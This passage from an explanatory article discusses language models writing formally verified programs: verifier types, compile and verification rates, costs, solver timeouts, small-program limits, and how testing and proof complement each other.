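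Rarity can't fully explain the scores, because Lean had the lowest in 2025 despite having a mathematics library of more than two million lines. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models had learned Lean mainly for proving theorems rather than verifying code. The type of verifier may also matter. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, distinguishes the "syntax barrier" of tools such as Dafny and Verus from the "search barrier" of Lean. In Dafny and Verus, the solver finds much of the proof if the model supplies the right annotations, while in Lean the model has to find more of the steps itself.

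A verifier exposes many of the silent errors that come with partial familiarity. Over Tan's second training run, the share of attempts that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%, but the share that verified rose only from 1–2% to about 10%. By the end, more than half of all attempts compiled but failed verification. Some of those programs were probably correct but unproved. In Python, all of them would have run, with nothing to distinguish the correct ones from the rest.

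Dafny rejects false invariants, but it doesn't check whether the specification describes the intended problem. Someone who knows the problem therefore gains more from checking the specification than the invariants.

### Cost, time limits and program size

Model calls are now a small part of the cost for short programs. With a limit of ten calls per task, GPT-5.4 cost Yao about $65 for all 423 tasks, or 25 cents per verified program, assuming that rereading cached text is free. Raising the limit to 50 calls only doubled the average number of tokens, because the loop stops once a task is solved. The hardest tasks used nearly three times the average.

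Writing the specification can take more effort. Sevenhuijsen and colleagues included a problem only if an expert could specify it within three hours, and the problems were short functions without loops. Proofs also add text that someone may have to maintain. Tan reports 3 to 10 lines of proof for each line of code in published projects, and large projects have taken experts years.

Solvers need time limits because some searches would otherwise run for hours or never finish. Timeouts were the most common error in Nagini, with 468 in the proof-only experiment. A longer limit can turn a rejection into an acceptance without any change to the program, so results from different set-ups aren't strictly comparable. A timeout is also poor feedback for the model because it doesn't identify the missing fact.

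Most of the evidence comes from small programs. Bursuc and colleagues say that solutions to their tasks are typically under 100 lines, and success fell as solutions grew longer. Tan built a harder benchmark from a verified cryptography library used in real products and describes the first results as weak. The 95% on short Lean tasks is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model would verify a whole repository.

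### Proof or stronger tests

A strong specification provides much of its value even without a proof. A script that checks the knapsack postcondition on random small inputs would quickly catch the greedy program, and it needs no invariants or lemmas. It would also accept a correct program that nobody can prove correct. If testing takes minutes and a proof takes days, testing is the better choice for most software, especially if the requirements change often.

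The case for proof is stronger when a rare failure would be serious. Random tests are unlikely to reach a fault that affects one input in a billion, but an attacker can look for that input. Bursuc and colleagues give the example of Shellshock, a security flaw in the Bash shell that went undiscovered for 25 years.

When a model can't solve a problem, a loop that tries enough candidates may return a wrong program that passes even good tests, as in the earlier calculation. A loop with a sound verifier and a strong specification would return nothing, however many candidates it tried.

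Testing and proof work well in sequence. A loop can first test each candidate against the postcondition and use any counterexample to correct the algorithm, then attempt a proof only for the programs that pass. If a program passes thousands of tests but the proof fails, the user has good evidence that it is correct but no guarantee. That may be enough for a packing tool but probably not for a cryptography library.
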